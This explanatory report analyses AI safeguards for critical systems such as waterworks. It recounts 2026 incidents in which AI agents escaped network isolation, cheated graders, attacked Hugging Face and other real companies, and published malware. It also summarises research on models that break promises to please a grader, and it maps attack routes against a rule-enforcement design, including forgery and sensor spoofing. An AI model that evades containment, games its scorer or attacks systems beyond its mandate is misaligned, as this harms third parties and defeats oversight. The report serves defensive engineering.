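The largest known case of AI systems working around their safeguards happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, which carry out long chains of actions without a person directing each step. OpenAI intended them to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around this restriction and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

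The agents were trying to pass the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents tried to disguise their cheating, but they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

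The attack did not improve their scores. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Some carried on after noting in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised. Others refused to take part.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in ways its developers did not intend. It also points to tasks that may have been impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also influenced each other. One paused because it recognised that it should not harm a real system, then continued after another agent posted "GO". It accepted permission from a peer that had no authority to give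 it, where an employee with doubts might have asked a manager.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found its Claude models had also entered real systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe the systems they attacked were part of the exercise.

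In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised this explanation. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued the task even when doing so could cause harm. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation. To check whether that belief explained its actions, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the recorded run and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still took offensive actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

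Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it. Anthropic found no sign that any model in these incidents had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

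The change in Anthropic's explanation is a good reason not to make a safeguard depend on intent. The company had the transcripts, the models and the ability to rerun them, but in its first account it still relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. The staff of a waterworks would have much less evidence from which to judge an AI's intent.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found another case during its hacking tests. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model created fake online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. It also lists incidents involving models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly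 told the agents what they must not do online.

These cases all took place in computer tests, and none involved an AI running a physical plant. In most of the tests, the AI's task was to break into something, which is very different from a dosing controller's job.

The incidents also differ in how well they fit the category of active attack. OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test, but their behaviour fits because they defeated network isolation, which is a safeguard. Anthropic's models made harmful and reckless attacks on real companies, but they reached the internet through a connection that was already open, so they did not have to defeat a safeguard to get there.

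The frequency of such behaviour is hard to estimate. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the same four incidents at that level of severity. But when it recreated part of the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. For a plant, the overall rate therefore matters less than whether its controller will face similar conditions, such as a task it cannot complete within the rules and access to more systems than it needs.

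### What outside experts dispute

Much of the public argument was about the word "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejects the word because the AI did what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts it for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not as a claim that the model had developed malicious goals. They disagree mainly about whether unintended means make an AI rogue, but an engineer can plan for either description with the same safeguard.

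A more serious objection comes from Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, who argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the models had no autonomy or intent and that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. On this view, stories about rogue AI let OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

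The companies' own accounts support Khlaaf on the engineering. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not applied its usual protections to these tests, and that an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. But while poor containment explains how the agents got out, it does not explain why they tried to. Plant operators also have to expect that some of their own containment will be poor.

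The OpenAI case seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators had suspected one. The limits of the independent investigation are a better reason for caution about what outsiders know. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI restricted the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt adds that its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

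### Why good behaviour in tests is limited evidence

A controller that aims to stay in service has a reason to behave well during tests, and so does one that has merely learned to get high scores. Either may produce the same test results as a controller that reliably does what its developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell some of these models apart. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Their experiment had three steps:

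1. They trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. One set of documents stated that the grader, the automatic process that scores the model, rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.
2. They gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
3. They compared how often the copies broke the promise.

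A version from late in training broke it 87% of the time when the documents had taught the model that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they had taught the model that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because a model might disbelieve a statement in its instructions, or recognise it as part of a test. They also applied the method to another model, a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had already trained to cheat for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

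If the late version of o3 correctly expects an examiner to reward honesty, the examiner would see it keep its promise 91% of the time. The same model would usually break the promise if it expected the examiner to reward something else, and more tests by the same examiner would not reveal this.

The experiment shows that a model's good behaviour can depend on what it believes its grader wants, and that this dependence can grow during training. It does not show that released models behave this way, because these versions had no safety training. Siding with a grader also does not amount to attacking a safeguard.

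A simple calculation shows what a successful test can and cannot tell the waterworks. Suppose the engineers believe that a new controller has a 90% chance of being sound, a 9% chance of being prone to misjudgment and a 1% chance of being hostile but well behaved in tests. Their test passes every sound controller, catches 95% of those prone to misjudgment and misses all the hostile ones. If the controller passes, the chances become:

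| Controller | Before the test | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 98.4% |
| Prone to misjudgment | 9% | 0.5% |
| Hostile but well behaved in tests | 1% | 1.1% |

The test provides excellent evidence about misjudgment but no reassurance about active attack. Hostile controllers make up a slightly larger share of those that pass, because the test removes most of the other bad controllers.

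Tests can also omit the conditions that matter. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope, and its pre-release checks did not reveal such severe behaviour. In the later simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would act on real systems.

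### How strong an adversary to assume

A safeguard's designer has to decide what an AI could do if it tried to defeat the safeguard. Wang and colleagues assume an all-knowing AI that seeks catastrophe, but one that runs on a separate device from the plant it controls and can attack only through software and networks, not by tampering with hardware. They also assume that people can write adequate safety rules, so an AI that persuades an engineer to approve a bad rule may defeat the plan without breaking any of its technical controls.

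Shah and colleagues make a weaker assumption. They plan for AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. They expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them, though progress could still be fast in calendar time. If they are right, developers can test defences on each generation of models and correct them before the next.

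The main argument for assuming an all-knowing AI is that experts have underestimated their models. OpenAI had tested its isolation, but the agents got through by combining flaws that nobody had known about. AISI had expected trouble, since its purpose is to find dangerous abilities, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that it was more severe than the institute had anticipated. Engineers who plan for an all-knowing AI avoid underestimating it, and they do not have to redesign the defence for every new model.

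However, few defences can meet that standard, and a designer who accepts nothing less may discard useful ones. Wang and colleagues rate alignment training and human intervention as no solution to active attack. Yet OpenAI found that the instructions and software it normally uses for ChatGPT could make the models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests. It also estimates that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, if it had been running. Neither measure would stop an infinitely intelligent adversary, but both could help against agents with limited intelligence, such as these.

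DeepMind's assumption is more practical for defences that engineers can update, such as monitoring software, than for equipment that stays in place for decades. A waterworks might replace its AI every year but keep the same pump and limiter for twenty. The limiter should therefore withstand a far more capable AI than the plant runs today. One way is to make the limiter's ceiling impossible to change over the network. An operator who needed to change it during a flood would then have to go to the pump, which is slower but may be acceptable at a staffed plant.

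A single estimate of the AI's strength may also become outdated during a task. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports computer engineer Daniel Alabi's view that OpenAI relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. Alabi argues that each new capability the model acquires should prompt a new assessment. At the waterworks, a controller that finds an engineer's password can do much more than it could a minute earlier, even though its model has not changed.

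### The case for dealing with people and plain error first

A sceptical plant manager could accept all of this evidence and still rank active attack last among the three threats. Waymo's cars have made errors on public roads, and intruders have reached industrial networks, but no disclosed case involves an AI attacking the safeguards of a plant it runs. Many plants also have weaknesses that an unskilled attacker could exploit, such as default passwords. With a limited budget, guarding against an AI's possible motives could take money from basic protections such as a second chlorine sensor.

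This argument is convincing for a plant like Hwaseong, where a fouled sensor or a stolen password is a more realistic danger than a prediction model that works against a limiter. The same priorities would provide some protection against a more capable AI later. For example, removing passwords from maintenance records stops both an intruder and a hostile controller from using them.

The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence about general-purpose agents, because few have run a plant. Suppose 20 waterworks had each used one for a year without an attack. That record would show with 95% confidence only that the attack rate is below about 14% per plant per year. Even that bound would be valid only if the agents were not waiting for a better moment to attack.

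The priorities should therefore change when a plant plans to let a general-purpose model issue commands or change settings. The engineers need to prepare for active attack before they connect the model, even if they consider an attack unlikely. They can decide which settings the model must never have access to, and practise running the plant without it while the operators still remember how to set a dose by hand.

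## Enforcing safety rules outside the AI: the Governable AI design

The limiter at the example waterworks enforces one rule, a ceiling on the dose. Wang and colleagues want to enforce any rule that people can write down precisely, and to protect the rules so well that no AI can change or avoid them. Their Governable AI design places a rule enforcement module between the AI and the actuators. The module is ordinary software with no learned parts, and it compares every command with fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on why the AI issued a command, so in principle it works against misjudgment, manipulation and active attack.

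### One command on its way to the wheels

In the paper's main example, a self-driving car, the AI runs on its own computer and has no direct connection to the sensors, steering, motor or brakes. These all connect to a gateway computer, which also runs the module. Wang and colleagues call the gateway the controller, although it contains no AI.

One of their rules caps the steering angle at a maximum that depends on the car's speed. They give no formula, but a plausible one would limit the sideways acceleration to 4 metres per second squared. For a car whose front and rear axles are 2.8 metres apart, that gives

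tan(maximum angle) = 4 × 2.8 ÷ speed².

The front wheels may then turn 6.4 degrees at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), but only 1.6 degrees at 20 metres per second. If the AI orders 10 degrees at the higher speed, the command travels like this:

1. The gateway passes the sensor readings to the AI.
2. The AI sends back its order for 10 degrees.
3. The module reads the car's speed, calculates a maximum of 1.6 degrees and finds that the order breaks the rule.
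4. The module changes the order to 1.6 degrees and sends it to the steering.

The module would pass an order for 1 degree unchanged. It can also refuse a command and return an error so that the AI can try again. Wang and colleagues treat a refusal as a "no operation", meaning the module sends nothing to the actuators.

Experts such as traffic specialists write the rules in language close to ordinary English. An interpreter translates the rules into a formal version, which a rule engine applies. The formal rules must not use probabilities or recursion, so the same command in the same state always has the same result. This makes thorough testing possible. With 300 speeds and 1,000 steering angles, for instance, a program can check all 300,000 combinations. Because the rules are separate from the engine, a traffic authority can also change a speed limit without asking programmers to rewrite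 the module.

### Signatures and the chain of trust

An AI that could edit the safety rules could get around them, so the design protects the rules with digital signatures. The owner signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Because a rule file may be long, the owner signs a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes.

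Updating the rules works as follows:

1. An authorised person plugs a USB key into a signing terminal. The terminal has no network connection and can stay switched off between signings.
2. The terminal calculates the hash of the new rules and passes it to a chip in the USB key.
3. The chip signs the hash. It created the private key itself and never releases it.
4. Someone copies the rules and the signature to the gateway.
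5. The module calculates the hash again and checks it against the signature, using a public key built into the module. It also checks the version number.
6. If everything matches, the module loads the new rules.

The copying in step 4 can use an insecure channel, because the module will detect any change to the file. The design can also require signatures from several people, such as three out of five officials, so that nobody can change the rules alone.

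The rule enforcement module needs similar protection, since an altered version could skip the checks. Its developers sign it with a different key. The gateway also contains a trusted platform module, a security chip that the checks made during startup rely on. The computer verifies the program that loads the operating system, then the operating system, then the rule enforcement module, and runs each only if its signature is valid. The signing terminals have the same protection.

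### Three assumptions and nine routes of attack

The guarantee depends on three assumptions, which Wang and colleagues label H1 to H3. H1 is that the AI and the critical system run on separate devices. H2 is that the AI can't tamper with hardware, for example by having a robot solder a wire to the brakes. H3 is that people can write rules which, if fully enforced, would prevent the foreseeable ways an AI could use a critical system to threaten society.

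Wang and colleagues then list nine routes to a dangerous command, P1 to P9.

| Threat | Route | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudgment or manipulation | P1: a flaw in the module | Short code, exhaustive tests and formal verification |
| Misjudgment or manipulation | P2: a gap in the rules | None, because H3 assumes adequate rules |
| Active attack | P3: going around the module to an actuator | The operating system gives only the module access to the actuators |
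| Active attack | P4: altering the module | Signature check before loading |
| Active attack | P5: altering the operating system | Trusted platform checks it at start-up |
| Active attack | P6: attacking the trusted platform | The platform protects itself |
| Active attack | P7: altering the signing software | Trusted platform on the signing terminal |
| Active attack | P8: altering the rules | Signature check before loading |
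| Active attack | P9: obtaining a private key | The key never leaves its chip |

Several of the nine defences depend on others. By the paper's reasoning, P3 stays closed only if the operating system is intact, which in turn requires the trusted platform to work. The defences against P4 and P7 also depend on the trusted platform, and the defence against P8 depends on those against P4, P7 and P9. A weakness in the trusted platform could therefore open six of the seven routes for active attack, including P6 itself. Yet the paper argues only very briefly that the platform is secure, asserting that it can protect itself as long as nobody tampers with the hardware.

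Wang and colleagues also dismiss P9 too quickly. They consider this route completely blocked because the private key cannot leave the chip without a physical attack. But in 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA in a widely used line of security chips, including some trusted platform modules. The chips created RSA keys with a hidden pattern, so an attacker could calculate some private keys from the matching public ones, even though the private keys had never left the chips.

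### The proof

The paper's formal proof is short. In plain terms, it runs like this:

1. Assume that a set of rules exists that turns every possible command, in every possible state, into an acceptable command.
2. Assume that the genuine module applies those rules exactly as written.
3. Assume that each public key matches only one private key, that checking a signature reverses the signing, and that no two files have the same hash.
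4. The gateway loads a module only after checking its signature, so the loaded module is the genuine one.
5. The module loads rules only after checking their signature, so the loaded rules are the ones in step 1.
6. The genuine module therefore applies adequate rules to every command, and everything it sends to the actuators is acceptable.

Written as a formula, with c for the AI's command, r for the rules and s for the state of the car, the conclusion is

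module(c, r, s) ∈ acceptable commands in state s, for every c and s.

The approach's main strength is that its conclusion holds however clever or hostile the AI is, because it covers every c and the formula does not include the AI's intentions.

But most of the safety comes from step 1, which is an assumption. It is much stronger than H3 as the paper first presents it, because it requires rules that work in every state, and rules that cover foreseeable risks may still fail in an unforeseen one. Step 2 assumes that the module has no flaws, so the proof does not rule out P1. The proof also leaves out P3, because it never considers a command that reaches the brakes without passing through the module.

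The proof also omits forgery. It models the signatures on the module and the rules as the result of someone signing the genuine files. An attacker who could produce a valid signature for a different file without the private key would therefore break the design without contradicting any step of the proof. Elsewhere, the paper cites research on the unforgeability of common signature schemes. That research usually shows that forging a signature is as hard as some mathematical problem, but not how hard that problem is.

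### What the experiments tested

Wang and colleagues tested the module on route planning. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to find a way across grids of passable and impassable squares. For each of three grid sizes, they generated ten random maps and ran each map ten times.

| Grid | AI alone | AI with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
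| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

When the AI tried to enter an impassable square, the module blocked the move and explained the violation. The AI then replanned until it produced a permitted step.

The striking improvement on the largest grid combines the effect of the rules with the effect of unlimited retries. A program that chose permitted moves at random would also eventually reach the destination on any small map with a route to it. A car on a road cannot wait while its AI makes several attempts. The paper does not report how many retries the AI needed or how long they took.

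A hundred successes in a hundred runs also don't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%, which is the 95% upper bound given by the 3/n rule if the runs are independent. If all ten runs on a map tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only ten trials, and the upper bound rises to about 26%.

The other tests concerned tampering. When the researchers altered the signed module, the Linux operating system would not run it, and when they altered the rule file, Linux would not open it. A program named "malicious_ai" then tried to open the actuator port directly, but Linux denied it access because only the module's process had permission.

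These tests show that existing software can perform the checks, but not that the checks would stop a skilled attacker. For example, the access rule in the published code identifies the port by its file name, so a program with administrator rights could probably get around the rule by creating a second name for the same device. The hostile program also ran on the same computer as the module, although H1 places the AI on a separate one.

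None of the experiments used a real vehicle, false sensor readings, a forged signature or an attack on the module while it was running. The planning results come from a model making ordinary mistakes, and the paper reports no separate figures for deliberately malicious commands.

### Rules need a true picture of the world

The grid experiment gave the module a perfect map. On a real road, even a simple rule such as "brake when encountering obstacles" depends on recognising obstacles. A camera image can have a million pixels, too many to test every combination, so another AI model will probably do the recognition. That model may misread the road, in which case the module would apply its rule correctly to wrong information.

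The rules most worth enforcing this way are those about quantities a simple sensor can measure, such as speed, steering angle, tank level or dose. But even these rules can fail if someone falsifies the measurement.

At the example waterworks, a safe order lies between 10 × demand + 2 and 10 × demand + 40 grams of chlorine a minute. A rule enforcement module could apply this range and adjust it as the demand changes. That would be better than a limiter fixed at 50 grams, which blocks every safe order during a flood. But an intruder could fake flood readings, so that the demand appears to be 8 milligrams per litre when it is really 1. The module would then calculate a safe range of 82 to 120 grams and pass an overdose of 90 grams, which the fixed limiter would have cut to 50.

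The module could even turn a good order into a bad one. If the AI disregarded the readings because of the dry weather and ordered the correct 20 grams, the module would raise the order to 82. The residual would reach 7.2 milligrams per litre, above the limit of 4. A flexible rule depends on the sensors much more than a fixed limit does, so the module needs measurements that an intruder can't change along with the AI's.

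### When doing nothing is dangerous

Sending nothing is safe on a grid, because the AI stays where it is. But a car at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres in the two seconds an AI might take to submit another plan. If the road bends or a child steps out, holding the last steering angle and speed can be fatal.

Strictly speaking, this does not contradict the proof. If "no operation" is unacceptable in some state, adequate rules must replace it with another command, such as braking. The paper also treats the absence of a command from the AI as "no operation", so the rules must produce a safe action in that case too. However, the prototype's logic begins when the module receives a command. A real car would need a timer that starts the braking if the AI sends nothing.

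H3 therefore requires more than a list of prohibitions. The rule writers must also specify a safe action for every state in which neither the AI's command nor doing nothing would be safe. This may be easy for a machine that can simply switch off, such as a factory press, but for a car in motorway traffic it means, in effect, writing a complete backup driver, which is most of the work of automating the driving.

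### Flaws in genuine software

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the code since its owner signed it, but not that the code is free of flaws. For example, OpenSSL, the cryptographic software used in the prototype, contained a flaw called Heartbleed for two years until April 2014, which let attackers read data from a server's memory. Genuine copies of OpenSSL had this flaw and would have passed a signature check.

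Wang and colleagues answer that the module can be small enough to verify completely. This is plausible for the rules and the code that applies them, but the gateway also runs Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. They also suggest building the module from existing rule engines such as Drools, a large general-purpose system that would be harder to verify completely.

The gateway verifies the module when it loads, so it can miss a later attack in which a specially constructed command exploits a flaw in the running module. Such an attack leaves the file on the disk unchanged and its signature valid. The AI sends commands to the module all day, so it has many chances to look for such a flaw.

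### Harm from permitted commands

A series of commands can do harm even if each one is acceptable. Suppose the example waterworks stores 60 kilograms of chlorine and receives a delivery every 48 hours. At the usual 20 grams a minute, the chlorine lasts 50 hours. But an AI could order 50 grams a minute, which leaves a residual of exactly 4 milligrams per litre on a normal day. Every order would pass, but the chlorine would run out after 20 hours, leaving the plant without any for the 28 hours until the next delivery.

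A rule on the total amount used would prevent this, but the module needs a record of past doses to apply it. Wang and colleagues restrict the decision logic to functions that do not change any stored information, because these are easier to verify. The gateway could keep the running total separately and supply it as part of the plant's current state. But the rule writers would first have to think of the total, and of every other quantity that can build up or run out.

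The same problem arises across a fleet. A rule might allow any car to stop at the side of a street, but a hundred cars that each obey it could block the way to a hospital. A module that monitors only its own car cannot detect this.

### Why key search is not the only way in

Wang and colleagues argue that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break the design's cryptography only by trying every possible key. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. They calculate that if each of the world's 8 billion people had a 128-core processor, with each core testing 3 billion keys a second, finding the key would still take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years.

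The arithmetic is correct, but it does not apply to the signatures in the design. The paper names RSA-3072, ECDSA and Ed25519 as the signature methods. In all three, the public key contains enough information to work out the private key. The protection depends on that calculation being difficult, and a better method can make it easier without trying every key.

RSA, for example, publishes a number that is the product of two secret primes. In a toy version, the number might be 3,233. An attacker could test thousands of possible private keys, or could divide 3,233 by each prime in turn until the sixteenth, 53, divides it exactly and gives 61. The private key then follows from simple arithmetic. Real RSA numbers are far too long for trial division, but mathematicians know much faster ways to factor a number.

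ECDSA and Ed25519 use elliptic curves. The owner computes the public key by adding a public point on a curve to itself a secret number of times. An attacker can use a well-known method to find the secret number, generating points in a random-looking sequence until two match. A match comes surprisingly early, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. For a 256-bit curve, the method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of the 2²⁵⁶ needed to try every number. Breaking RSA-3072 takes roughly the same effort with the best published methods.

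The paper's imaginary computers show how much the method matters, if each step takes one processor cycle:

| Steps needed | Time on the imaginary computers |
|---|---|
| 2²⁵⁶ (all the keys, found on average halfway) | 6 × 10⁴⁷ years |
| 2¹²⁸ (best published methods) | 3.5 billion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (hypothetical better method) | 13 years |
| 2⁸⁰ (hypothetical still better method) | under 7 minutes |

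Nobody has 8 billion such processors, and 3.5 billion years is still a comfortable margin. But that margin assumes the best method published so far, and nobody has proved that a much faster one does not exist. If one does, an adversary with infinite intelligence would presumably find it. Wang and colleagues do say that the guarantees hold only as long as the underlying mathematical assumptions do, but this qualification considerably weakens their claim about key search.

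An attack by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly a security margin can shrink. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work needed to recover a key from the smallest version, HAWK-256, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. For keys of the same length, a single 3 GHz core doing one step per cycle would need about a minute and a half instead of 195 years. The model took about 60 hours to develop and verify the attack. The two larger versions of HAWK also lost much of their margin but remain impractical to break.

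### The findings of November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several new encryption and signature standards. These standards are meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. One of them, the signature standard ML-DSA, is an obvious candidate for a future version of the Governable AI design.

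The attack does not break the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack gains its advantage only as one dimension of the lattice grows very large. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the standards keep this dimension at 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG expects improvements to the attack, but it is unclear whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, remains confident in them.

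A separate discovery matters more for the signatures that Wang and colleagues name. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies did not name the systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice attack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre's chief technology officer did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

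The best public clue is a US National Security Agency (NSA) list of methods that its operators should find and remove. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) notes that the list includes Ed25519 and the 256-bit curve P-256, which ECDSA often uses, but not RSA. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) similarly infers that some curves are no longer strong enough, and that AI has probably not made progress on factoring.

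This reading is plausible but unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin note that none of the listed methods is approved for US national security systems, so a list of unapproved methods would include them anyway. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence AI has cracked modern encryption. But Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google did not explain why it singled out that curve.

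An engineer building a rule enforcement module today should therefore avoid Ed25519 and P-256, even though the case against them is incomplete. Switching algorithms costs little before installation but may be very expensive afterwards. Where ML-DSA is not yet available, the NSA accepts RSA-3072 or the larger curve P-384 as a stopgap.

### If someone could forge a signature

An attacker who could forge a signature could write a rule that permits every command, and the module would load it as genuine. The attacker could also deliver the rule easily, because the design lets rule files travel over an insecure channel and relies on the module to check the signature on arrival. Requiring three out of five officials to sign would not help if all five used the same signing method. This would create a common-cause failure, in which an attacker who could forge one signature could forge the others.

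A better arrangement requires two signatures based on different mathematics, such as RSA-3072 and ML-DSA, so an attacker has to break both. CIRG encourages such combinations. The operators could also deliver rule updates by hand, which would protect the module from a remote attacker even if both signature methods failed.

Replacing a broken signature method is harder than choosing a good one at the start. The public key is built into the module, so changing the key requires a new module, which the old gateway will check using the old method. If an attacker can already forge that method's signatures, the gateway cannot distinguish the engineers' replacement from the attacker's. The engineers must either make the change before the method fails or visit every gateway in person. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms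 in software, hardware and firmware while a system keeps working. This ability matters more for a limiter that stays in place for twenty years than for a web browser that updates every month.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US standards that quantum computers threaten and those that should replace them. Signatures are at risk only once somebody can forge them, because a signature recorded today contains nothing for an attacker to decrypt later. A gateway is therefore safe if it stops trusting the old keys before forgery becomes possible. It must stop trusting all of them, since a forger needs only one that the gateway still accepts.

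### Trying to prove that the rules are adequate

Governable AI assumes that the safety rules are adequate and focuses on enforcing them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, addresses how to define those rules. It proposes a family of methods that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide this evidence themselves, as builders of other critical systems already do.

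For the chlorine dose, the world model is the formula for the residual, and the specification is that the residual must stay between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre. The proof can allow for some uncertainty. If the true demand may differ from the estimate by up to e milligrams per litre in either direction, the plant is safe with any order between

10 × (estimated demand + e) + 2 and 10 × (estimated demand − e) + 40 grams a minute.

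With an estimated demand of 1 and an e of 0.5, that range is 17 to 45 grams. If a module enforced this range, engineers could check the reason for its limits, which is a clear improvement on assuming that the rules are adequate.

Critics object that a proof about a model is only as reliable as the model, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough. The chlorine formula doesn't account for chlorine that breaks down in the pipes on a hot day. A model of a city street would have to include ice, loose dogs, drunk pedestrians and other drivers' guesses about what the car will do. If the world model omits something important, the system can still do harm even though the proof is mathematically correct, and an attacker would look for such omissions.

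The objection is very strong for a general-purpose AI acting in the open world. It is much weaker for a pump, a valve or a robot arm in a fenced area, where engineers have decades of measurements and can choose generous safety margins. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that its research directions could produce guarantees without making AI systems uncompetitive. That seems realistic for narrow physical systems. For a robotaxi, a proof might cover braking distances, but pedestrian recognition would still rely on testing.

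Progress since 2024 has helped most with the mathematics. Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme that funded tools for building such models and proofs. According to SMBlog, AI has also become very good at solving hard mathematical problems. This should make proofs easier to produce, but mathematical skill cannot replace physical measurements, such as the friction of a road. The guarantee of the RoboGuard filter for robots likewise holds only if a language model has interpreted the scene correctly.

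We can at least tell from a proof when it no longer applies. In the chlorine example, the safe range narrows from both ends as e grows, and shrinks to a single value when e reaches 1.9 milligrams per litre. If the plant's uncertainty about the demand is greater than that, no order is provably safe. The module should then call an operator, who can test the water by hand before setting the dose.

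## Choosing a combination of defences

Every safeguard fails sometimes, so engineers usually put several between an AI controller and the harm it could do. They often estimate the chance that all of them will fail by multiplying their failure rates, which is reliable only if the safeguards fail independently.

### One checker against three threats

Suppose an AI controller gives one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, and a checker between the AI and the actuator misses one unsafe command in 1,000. If the checker's misses have nothing to do with the AI's errors, unsafe commands get through at a rate of

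10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or about once in 114 years.

Now suppose that 5% of the AI's unsafe commands have a cause that also defeats the checker, such as a fouled sensor that both of them read. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two or more protections at once. The checker lets through all of that 5% and one in 1,000 of the rest, so the rate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

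or about once in 2.2 years. Making the checker a hundred times more accurate would barely change this, because nearly all the dangerous commands now get through for the shared reason. Giving the checker its own sensor would help much more. If that halved the shared fraction to 2.5%, it would nearly halve the rate too.

An outsider with a copy of the checker can search for an unsafe command that it misses, then use that command in every attack. At 100 tries a second, the search takes an average of ten seconds. The rate of dangerous commands then depends on how often the outsider attacks, so multiplying the two original rates no longer predicts it.

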